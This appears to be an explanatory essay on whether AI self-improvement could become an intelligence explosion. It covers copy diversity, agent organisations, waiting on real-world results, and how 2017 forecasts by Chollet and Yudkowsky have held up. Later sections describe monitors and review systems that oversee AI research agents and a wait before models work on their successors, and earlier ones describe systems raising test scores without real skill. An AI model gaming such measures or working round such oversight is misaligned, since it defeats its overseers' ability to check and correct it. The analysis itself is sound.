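| Number of copies | Varied copies (*b* = 1) | Similar copies (*b* = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.4 | 3.8 |

A thousand varied copies progress faster than a million similar ones, and it would take about three billion similar copies to match them. The number of copies has little effect in the formula because it enters only through a logarithm, whereas the spread among them multiplies the result.

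Exact copying helps by reducing *a*. When one agent finds a better method, the others can load its notes or its parameters without losing anything. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, says that identical systems could even average the adjustments each had learned from its own experience. People cannot combine what they have learned in this way. But even if *a* falls to zero, the gain is *b*(0.577 + ln *N*), which still shrinks in proportion to *b*.

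Henrich raised much the same worry when Patel interviewed him. He thought AI had great potential to expand the collective brain, but pointed out that many human innovations began as copying mistakes. Wars, bad weather and pandemics also repeatedly force people to try new things, and a very uniform AI society might lack such shocks. Patel suggested that AI would let people copy an entire successful company, including its culture, a thousand times. Henrich replied that the same company might not work a decade later, when everything around it had changed, although keeping many different versions could solve this.

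Some variety seems easy to add. The model that wrote its own practice environments repeated itself far less once Liu and colleagues gave it new documents to read each time. Copies can also have different instructions, training or makers. A blind spot that all the copies inherited is harder to remove, as KataGo's trouble with surrounded groups showed.

### Generations of learners

Training new agents from scratch can also create variety. In 2024, Jonathan Cook, Chris Lu and colleagues trained successive generations of artificial agents on small tasks, such as reaching several goals in the right order. Each new agent could watch one from the previous generation and explore for itself. The last generation did better than an agent that had the same total experience in a single lifetime.

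The wheel experiment with French students lacked this comparison. The result suggests that passing knowledge on can be better than having more practice, at least when learners both imitate and explore. One plausible reason is that an agent with a long history gets stuck in its early habits, while a newcomer can keep what works and drop the rest.

The tasks were tiny, and people designed them and decided when each generation ended. But all the generations ran inside one research programme on ordinary computers, so a single system that restarted its learners could get a benefit we might have attributed to a society.

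### Learning to run an organisation

A large group of agents also needs a structure. Genewein and colleagues discuss "group agents", a term from philosophy for organisations that have beliefs and aims distinct from those of their members. A fully automated company might be one. It could solve problems that are beyond any single agent in it, just as a research institute can do work that no one scientist could do alone.

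They describe two ways to organise such groups. In an agent economy, agents trade services, and prices and auctions coordinate the work with no one in charge. In the centralised form, the members might all be copies of one agent. Human organisations need many layers of management partly because nobody can talk to thousands of people. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers.

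Human groups gain from working in parallel and from specialising. Genewein and colleagues think today's agents gain mostly from working in parallel, because a group's "specialists" are often the same model with different instructions. They leave open whether a uniform group can be more than the sum of its members. If agents did specialise, the resources they saved could be used to run more agents and specialise further, and the group would thereby improve itself. As a human example, they note that Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food, even with all the books he needed.

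In 2025 Patel put the sceptical case to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who had co-written a scenario in which AI agents automate AI research in 2027. He said that no human bureaucracy had ever worked very efficiently from the start. He argued that people on the savannah 200,000 years ago already had advantages over other animals but couldn't have invented the joint-stock company, which took a long period of cultural evolution. He asked why a society of AI agents wouldn't need such a period too.

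Alexander answered that companies would train the agents to cooperate. Ants and bees cooperate closely because they share genes, and copies of one AI could share goals even more fully. The agents would also have read management books and could practise in teams in simulated environments. Kokotajlo added that they could borrow human institutions, with a hierarchy, defined roles and a workplace chat system.

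Patel said he wasn't worried about goals, but he doubted that agents would know how to run a huge organisation whose members think very fast and constantly get copied, which no human has ever had to do. Kokotajlo called this doubt reasonable and accepted that building the organisation might take longer than the six to eight months in the scenario. When Patel suggested five years, Kokotajlo replied that at 50 times human speed this would give the agents about 250 years of thinking time.

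Borrowed institutions are a strong answer, because the agents wouldn't have to repeat all of human history. The point about speed is weaker, because an organisation learns whether its structure works by seeing how its projects turn out. If each project depends on a training run that takes a month, the agents get 12 results a year however fast they think. Kokotajlo accepted much of this. He assumed that extra minds working in parallel bring steeply diminishing returns, and he expected computing power for experiments to be one of the main bottlenecks.

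Patel also brought up Henrich's examples of European explorers who starved in places where local people found plenty to eat. Alexander replied that Aboriginal Australians had a head start of 50,000 years. A team of modern botanists trying to learn which Australian plants are safe to eat would need far less time, though they would still have to go to Australia and test the plants.

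## How much contact with the world self-improvement needs

Alexander's botanists would still have to wait for the results of their plant tests, however fast they could think. In the reply published by MIRI, Yudkowsky accepted that learners need some experience, but not that they need a lot. For example, an AI might learn to use an octopus's body in three days rather than three decades. He compared inferring "a lot" from "some" to calling a supernova harmless because it isn't infinitely hot.

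The limit premise therefore depends on a quantity, which is how much of each round of improvement has to wait for the outside world.

### A thousand times faster

In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster make progress about 50 times faster. Let *w* be the share of each research cycle that they spend waiting for something outside their own heads. Faster thinking shortens only the rest of the cycle, so the speed-up is

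1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/1000)

For this to equal 50, *w* has to be about 2%. The table shows how much depends on that number.

| Share spent waiting (*w*) | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 2% | 48 | 50 |
| 20% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |

The speed-up cannot exceed 1/*w*, so beyond a certain point faster thinking hardly helps. Yudkowsky's imaginary researchers have no laboratories and wait only for their computers, so his 2% applies to AI research on computers. The figure for medicine would be much higher.

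Nobody has measured *w*, and it probably isn't a fixed number. Yudkowsky's other guess was that computers 1,000 times faster would speed up today's research at most fivefold. If the gain is close to fivefold, today's researchers spend about 80% of each cycle waiting for computers. That is consistent with his guess of 2% only if the faster researchers switch to smaller experiments, as he assumed. So *w* is the waiting that remains after people have avoided as much as they can, and we can't find it by timing a laboratory today.

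The closest thing to evidence is *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), for which the research organisation Forethought interviewed five researchers from leading AI companies. It asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster. Forethought concluded that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. This 900-fold increase in labour also isn't the same as thinking 900 times faster, because the copies can't start the second step of a project until the first is finished. With *w* at 2%, thinking 900 times faster would speed up research about 47 times, but thinking 30 times faster would speed it up only about 19 times. How much the extra copies add to that depends on how much of the work they can do in parallel.

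In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with fewer researchers and less time than today's companies, but the same total computing power. They argue that anyone who expects it to achieve much less should expect a company with many very fast automated researchers to achieve correspondingly more. This is a useful check on our intuitions, but because some waiting is unavoidable, the slow company could fall far behind even if the fast one couldn't get equally far ahead. If *w* is 20%, slowing thinking down tenfold makes each cycle 8.2 times as long, while speeding it up tenfold makes progress only 3.6 times faster.

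### The Goodhart singularity

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most of what we want AI to do, the wait would be long. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Reed expects an isolated data centre full of AI researchers to keep raising its test scores without getting much better at the real work that the tests stand for. (He warns readers that he makes bombastic claims, often flippantly.)

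Reed argues that AI systems seem to get good at whatever they have practised, so a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. Code is both the record of a programmer's work and the work itself, so a model that learns to predict code is practising programming. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He adds that learning more efficiently from each example doesn't help if there are no relevant examples.

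He doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. On SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions automatic graders accept. Extending Hayek's point about markets, he also argues that customers reveal what they want partly by what they buy, so some of the information a simulator would need doesn't exist until the product is on sale.

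Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, and it fails within minutes. But he plays rarely, whereas a thousand copies of an AI could play a thousand games against people in the same 12 hours and pool what they learned. The copies would need as much contact with the world per game as he does, but together they could get more of it in a day than he will in his life.

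A stronger reply is that a system could leave the data centre knowing little about running a company and learn quickly on the job, as new managers do. Reed answers that researchers couldn't develop such a good learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on, as evolution had. But evolution's problems didn't include companies, aeroplanes or software, and people learned to manage all three. So the practice problems may only need to be varied, and computers can already generate games and simulated worlds. We don't know whether these are varied enough, since a game with fixed rules leaves out much of what makes a company hard to run.

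Reed accepts that coding is an exception, and that AI companies could get some of the missing data by building their own factories and recording the workers. He also thinks superintelligence is possible. If his argument is right, general superintelligence will take years of costly deployment, but that does not mean AI will stall near the human level.

### An explosion through deployment

Patel also thinks AI has to learn at work, but he sees this as a possible route to an intelligence explosion. He has in mind *continual learning*, in which a model keeps improving from its own experience after release. Today's systems mostly rely on written notes between sessions. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he compares this to a music school where each student plays the saxophone once and then leaves notes for the next complete beginner.

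If models could learn continually, each copy could share what it learned on its job with all the others. Patel calls the possible result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, quotes his claim that this could happen even without further progress in algorithms.

A million copies of an AI would collect about 2,700 years of experience in a single day, but none of them would have seen how a month-long project begun that day turned out. More copies can observe more situations at once and encounter rare events sooner, but they still have to wait for slow results.

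Patel also expects diminishing returns. In a passage that a reader quotes on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he doubts that the millionth AI consultant would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed, and suggests that the gains might follow a power law. If, for illustration, errors fell in proportion to *n*<sup>−0.3</sup>, where *n* is the number of copies, the first thousand copies would remove 87% of a single copy's errors, and the next thousand only about 2% more. Growth would then slow unless better models kept getting new kinds of work to learn from. New work seems likely to keep coming for a while, since employers would give the models harder jobs as they improved.

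*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) turned this into a dilemma for AI companies, which were paying for environments that teach models one skill at a time. Patel argued that if models will soon learn on the job, this training is pointless, and if they won't, general AI isn't close. A company could answer that it needs only a few of these skills, above all programming and running experiments, to automate the search for a better way to learn. A co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, who expects an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory, replied on the podcast's website that the two seriously disagreed only about continual learning.

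### Speed limits set by use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that use in the world limits the pace of AI. They call AI a "normal technology" and expect its effects to take decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out their four stages:

- Invention produces new methods, such as a new way to train a model.
- Innovation turns the methods into products.
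- Adoption happens when people and firms choose to use the products.
- Diffusion happens when organisations, laws and norms change to suit them.

In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan argues that every stage has a speed limit. He cites early figures showing that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. He also compares AI with electricity in factories. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work.

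His claim that adoption limits innovation matters most for self-improvement. He argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades.

Testing self-driving cars on the road can take years, but a developer with enough money can shorten that by running more cars. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Ten thousand cars would need only about six weeks, though the developer would first have to build them and get permission to drive them.

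A more serious objection to using this case against self-improvement is that a company that builds a better AI research agent can start using it the same day, without persuading a hospital to adopt it or getting a law changed. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, restates their thesis as a claim about consequences, because benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI. The newsletter says the thesis holds even if AI improves itself. So they could be right about the economy even if a laboratory's systems were improving explosively.

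That position assumes people keep control over deployment, but a system able to act without permission wouldn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it. The newsletter also says many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the systems. Limits that people choose can be a good idea, but people can remove them, so they aren't evidence of a natural ceiling. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI will spread slowly where safety is critical, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI could change human life.

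### A floor under the generation time

Waiting for the world also affects the shape of growth. Many models of self-improvement use the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>

where *A* is capability. If *r* is greater than 1, capability rises towards infinity as it approaches a finite date. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, but the equation might still describe the early part of an explosion.

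He shows that the asymptote is much harder to reach when improvement comes in rounds, as it really does, than when it is treated as continuous. Each round takes some time and adds a finite amount, so a finite number of rounds can't add up to infinity. An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many rounds before some date, which is possible only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.

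Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who also invented Solomonoff induction. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

After four years, they have completed infinitely many rounds. If the times instead fell as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time would grow without limit, so there would be no asymptote, no matter how much each round added.

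If each round of self-improvement requires contact with the world, the round must last at least as long as that contact takes. Suppose that 2% of Solomonoff's first round, or about 15 days, is waiting that no one can shorten. Every later round then takes at least 15 days, so there can never be more than about 25 in a year, and the asymptote disappears.

Growth could still be extremely fast. If each round kept doubling the speed of computers, 25 rounds in a year would make them more than 30 million times faster. If the unavoidable wait were 20% of the first round, or about 146 days, speed would eventually multiply by about 5.7 each year, compared with 1.4 without any self-improvement. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential even when every round takes the same time. If each round adds the square of the current capability, five rounds take capability from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806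 and then 3,263,442.

No real process could continue like this for long. Ord thinks it plausible that automation would first shorten the rounds, and that growth would then be exponential at a much higher rate before levelling off. In the version of his paper that Forethought published, he warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

Contact with the world would hold growth to the steady pace that Chollet expects only if the minimum wait in each round kept rising. Suppose the first wait is *c*, and each round doubles both capability and the next wait. After *n* rounds, capability is 2<sup>*n*</sup> times its starting level and the time taken is *c*(2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1), so capability grows linearly with time.

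This assumption has some basis, because as systems take on longer projects, it may take longer to find out whether a new version is better at them. A test of whether an AI can run a shop for a year takes a year. But a system that works faster than people do could finish many other long projects quickly, and developers might find reliable early signs of success. Nobody has shown that the waits for test results would grow as fast as this argument requires.

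### From a minute to twelve years

The wait depends on the kind of contact. The delays in this table are illustrative, and the last column gives the number of rounds that could fit into ten years if each needed the result of the one before.

| Kind of contact | Example | Delay | Rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | A short test | 1 minute | About 5 million |
| Training a model | A large training run | 3 months | 40 |
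| Wet-lab experiment | Growing one human cell into a million, at one division a day | 20 days | About 180 |
| Clinical trial | Five-year survival of cancer patients | 5 years | 2 |
| Institutional reform | A new curriculum, from a child's first school year to the last | 12 years | None |

People can shorten some of these delays. A company can train a smaller model or use more computers. In the 1990s, American regulators began approving HIV drugs on the basis of blood tests instead of waiting to see how many patients died. But a shortcut like the blood tests is reliable only if someone has already checked it against the slow result, and the child in the last row will still take twelve years to go through school.

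Self-improvement in software mainly needs the first two kinds of contact. Even there, fast improvements can depend on slower ones. Ord notes that an AI can redesign its own harness in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model inside stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. An AI company that had to wait for new chips might therefore progress quickly at first, then slow down until the chips arrived.

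The bottom rows matter to self-improvement only if an AI that designs AI has to learn from medicine or politics to keep improving. Reed thinks general ability requires this kind of experience. If he is wrong, an AI could become far better at designing AI within a few years, but it would still have to wait five years to find out how many patients survived that long on a new cancer drug.

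## How the claims of 2017 have held up

We can't yet check most forecasts about how far self-improvement will go, but Chollet and Yudkowsky also made some claims in 2017 that we can compare with nine years of events. The table shows how well each of these claims has held up as of early December 2026.

| Claim | Who made it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems are narrowly specialised | Chollet | True in 2017, contradicted since |
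| Many people, not one person, will create superhuman AI | Chollet | Borne out so far |
| This will take centuries | Chollet | Unsettled, but looks doubtful |
| Brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI | Chollet | Probably contradicted |
| Superhuman AI couldn't develop AI greater than itself | Chollet | Untested |
| A machine could learn to reason from scratch, as one learned Go | Yudkowsky | Untested |
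| A unified agent would avoid the failings of human science | Yudkowsky | Untested |

### Specialised machines

Chollet wrote that the AI systems of 2017 were "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go or sorting images into 10,000 categories. That was fair at the time, but today a single model can write software, prove theorems and criticise a research paper. GPT-6 Astra has also done well at games it had never seen.

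Current models are still uneven in ability. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for a research project and then wrote papers that reviewers clearly rejected. Chollet could say that such systems are specialised in tasks that people have written about or that a computer can check. But those tasks include much of mathematics and programming, so that description no longer tells us much about what the systems can't do.

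### Many people, but perhaps not centuries

Chollet expected superhuman AI to come from civilisation as a whole, "over timescales we can barely comprehend". He was right that many people would be involved. The companies with the leading models employ thousands of staff, train the models on text by millions of authors, and use vast computing power on chips that other companies make. This doesn't count against Yudkowsky, who disagreed with Chollet about what the first such machine could do once built and never claimed that one person would build it.

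The claim about centuries is harder to judge because Chollet didn't say when they began. If they began with early mathematics, the claim is true of almost any modern invention. If they began in 2017, he seems to have changed his mind, since he told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he now expected general AI in about five years instead of ten. General AI needn't be superhuman, but it would be odd if general AI took five years and superhuman AI took centuries.

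### Were brains ever the bottleneck?

If human thinking was never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, having machines do some of that thinking should hardly speed up the work. AI companies have now tried using machines this way on a large scale.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that by its own measurements it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. People still set the priorities and had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

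Eleven days later, Anthropic published its own rating of its AI research and development, using a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February; none of the work had reached AL5.

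Anthropic based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that no standard method exists for such measurements and that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

Both companies were measuring how much work AI does, which isn't the same as how much faster research goes. If AI writes all the code but everyone then waits a month for a training run, the gain may be small. Anthropic's safety policy therefore has a threshold for the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold is met when the company makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace, and AI is a plausible cause of a substantial part of the gain.

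In August, Anthropic reported that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR, which saw an unredacted version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, though, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

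METR's broader study, published on 5 November, found that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5, and that its estimate later rose to about 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

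METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in the improvement of Anthropic's models, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. The pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level. If we simply divide the extra 0.9 in proportion, AI contributed about 0.7, and without AI the pace would have risen only to about 1.2 times its earlier level.

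If METR is right, this is strong evidence against Chollet's claim about brains. A defender could object that the agents mostly write code, fix broken infrastructure and monitor experiments. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a tiny share of what its agents produced. But researchers used to do the coding, repairs and monitoring with their brains, and it took time they could have spent on something else.

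In a May 2024 post, Chollet argued that using language models to write a hundred times more low-quality papers would slow science down. He may be right, but the companies are mainly using the models to write software and run experiments.

METR's figure warrants caution, even for the easily checked tasks it covers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details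 were commercially sensitive and would help other developers to speed up too.

Chollet's wider point about bottlenecks holds up better. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Suppose they were right, and let *w* again be the share of each research cycle that AI doesn't speed up. For the overall pace to rise only 1.9 times, we need

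1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/12) = 1.9

which gives a *w* of about 48%. Even infinitely productive researchers would then raise the pace only to about 2.1 times its old level, unless they also found ways to shorten the rest of the cycle. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, so the employees may simply have overestimated. It also saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

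### Can AI develop a greater AI?

Chollet claimed that a superhuman AI couldn't develop one greater than itself, any more than a person can. This can't be tested yet because nobody has a generally superhuman AI. AI systems now help to build better AI systems, but none has built its successor without people. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

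Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. A model can also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and the company thought Mythos 5.2 wasn't close to that.

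So far AI development looks much as Chollet predicted, with AIs contributing to a civilisation that uses them to build better ones. He seems to have been wrong about speed, because he expected the pace to stay roughly linear. A pace that nearly doubles in a year isn't linear on the index METR used, although the same progress could be linear on another scale.

Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully autonomous self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that the work people still do will be no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over. Choosing a research direction may be harder to automate, since it takes longer to find out whether the choice was good.

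People may also delay the test on purpose. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it dangerous for any company to let a model build its successor without human involvement. He thought AI couldn't do this yet but might soon. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

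A rule like this sets a minimum generation time. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 90-day wait allows at most four. This is a real limit that comes from a system's surroundings, but it depends on people enforcing it.

### Learning to reason from scratch

Nobody has built the "AGI Zero" that Yudkowsky thought might overtake people at reasoning. The leading systems were all trained first on an enormous amount of human text, and then on problems with checkable answers.

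Language models developed more like the first AlphaGo, which started from human games. In the reply published by MIRI, Yudkowsky also allowed for this route. He asked why people's general problem-solving abilities couldn't "be compressed into a database for initialization" if self-play alone couldn't teach them. Pretraining does something like this, so he was right that human thinking was easier to pass on to a machine than Chollet's account suggested. But it also means the best evidence since 2017 comes from machines that learned from human culture.

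The version of AlphaGo trained without human games came less than two years after the version trained with them. Language models became useful several years ago, and there is still no equivalent that learned to reason without human text, but this isn't strong evidence that one is impossible. Human text is cheap to obtain and works well, so companies have little reason to train without it.

In March 2023, Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4, which was trained on human text, was a bit smarter than he had expected the technology to get.

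Another of his examples has partly come true. He asked whether Chollet really thought an AI couldn't crack the protein folding problem and then use any biological system it liked. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 solved a problem that people had been unable to solve, predicting the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. But it needed to train on roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over several decades, and it didn't go on to build biological machinery.

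### One agent or a large organisation

Yudkowsky expected a single unified agent to avoid the bureaucratic failings of human science, but no such agent has yet run a research programme, so there are no results to compare with those of human institutions.

The closest thing is Anthropic's own population of agents, about 30,000 of which were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Since Yudkowsky counts a well-coordinated group as one agency, he might count these agents as one if they worked towards a single goal without human direction. In practice, people supervise them, and they have acquired something like a bureaucracy. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions Anthropic analysed that month. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and passes about 50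 cases a week to people.

These checks exist because the company can't be sure what its agents will do, and they probably slow the work somewhat. We don't know whether the agents would do better research without them. Agents may also fail in ways that human bureaucracies don't, such as thousands of copies making the same mistake. The limited record favours large organisations that combine people and machines, but only because nobody has tried the alternative.

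### Chollet's later definition of intelligence

Chollet has continued to develop his view of intelligence since 2017. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defined it as efficiency in acquiring skills. natgurlain, in *The Difference Between Knowing More and Being Smarter*, summarises this as the ability to learn new tasks with limited experience and prior information. Leaving out the details, a system's intelligence is higher when the ratio

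difficulty of what it learns / (built-in knowledge + experience)

is higher across a range of tasks. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, the first is much more intelligent. AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games, so by this definition it was more skilled than any human player without being more intelligent.

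The definition also lets Chollet count a model as very useful but not very intelligent if it needed trillions of words to become useful. But an intelligence explosion requires only skill at designing AI, and it doesn't matter much how inefficiently a model acquired that skill.

Chollet published the first ARC test with the paper to measure how well a system solves unfamiliar puzzles. Language models did badly on it for years, until OpenAI's o3 did well in December 2024. In a January 2025 post quoted on Simon Willison's blog, Chollet took a passing score to mean that a system had some "fluid intelligence" and wasn't relying purely on memorised skill. He added that people could infer rather little from it about how close the system was to human intelligence.

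This change in the models was his main reason for shortening his timeline later in 2025. By then he had also left Google and co-founded Ndea, a laboratory trying to build AI that learns as efficiently as people do. None of this commits him to predicting an intelligence explosion, because someone can expect general AI by 2030 and still expect it to level off soon afterwards.

More recently, in a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", which would limit how far it can be improved. He compared improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since at some point the ball is already nearly a perfect sphere. Towell agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height, but thinks the post is mostly wrong.

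There certainly are limits of this kind. Someone who wants to estimate a fair coin's chance of heads from its flips alone, with a typical error of one percentage point, needs about 2,500 flips, since

√(0.5 × 0.5/2,500) = 0.01

No observer, however intelligent, can get the same accuracy from 25 flips. But an observer who can weigh the coin and film the tosses might need far fewer flips, so the limit depends partly on what else the observer can measure. A clever observer may think of measurements that others have missed.

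The new argument is better than the one from the no free lunch theorem, because it sets a limit in worlds with regularities as well as in worlds without them. But to tell how much a machine could improve on people, we would have to know how close people already are to the limit. If a scientist needs 20 experiments where an ideal scientist would need 10, a machine can at most double her efficiency. If the ideal scientist would need only one, the gain could be up to twentyfold. Nobody has measured this gap for scientific research or for designing AI.

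A system can also achieve more even if its efficiency is limited. A machine that learned no more from each experiment than a good scientist does could still run more experiments, remember all the results and share them with thousands of copies.
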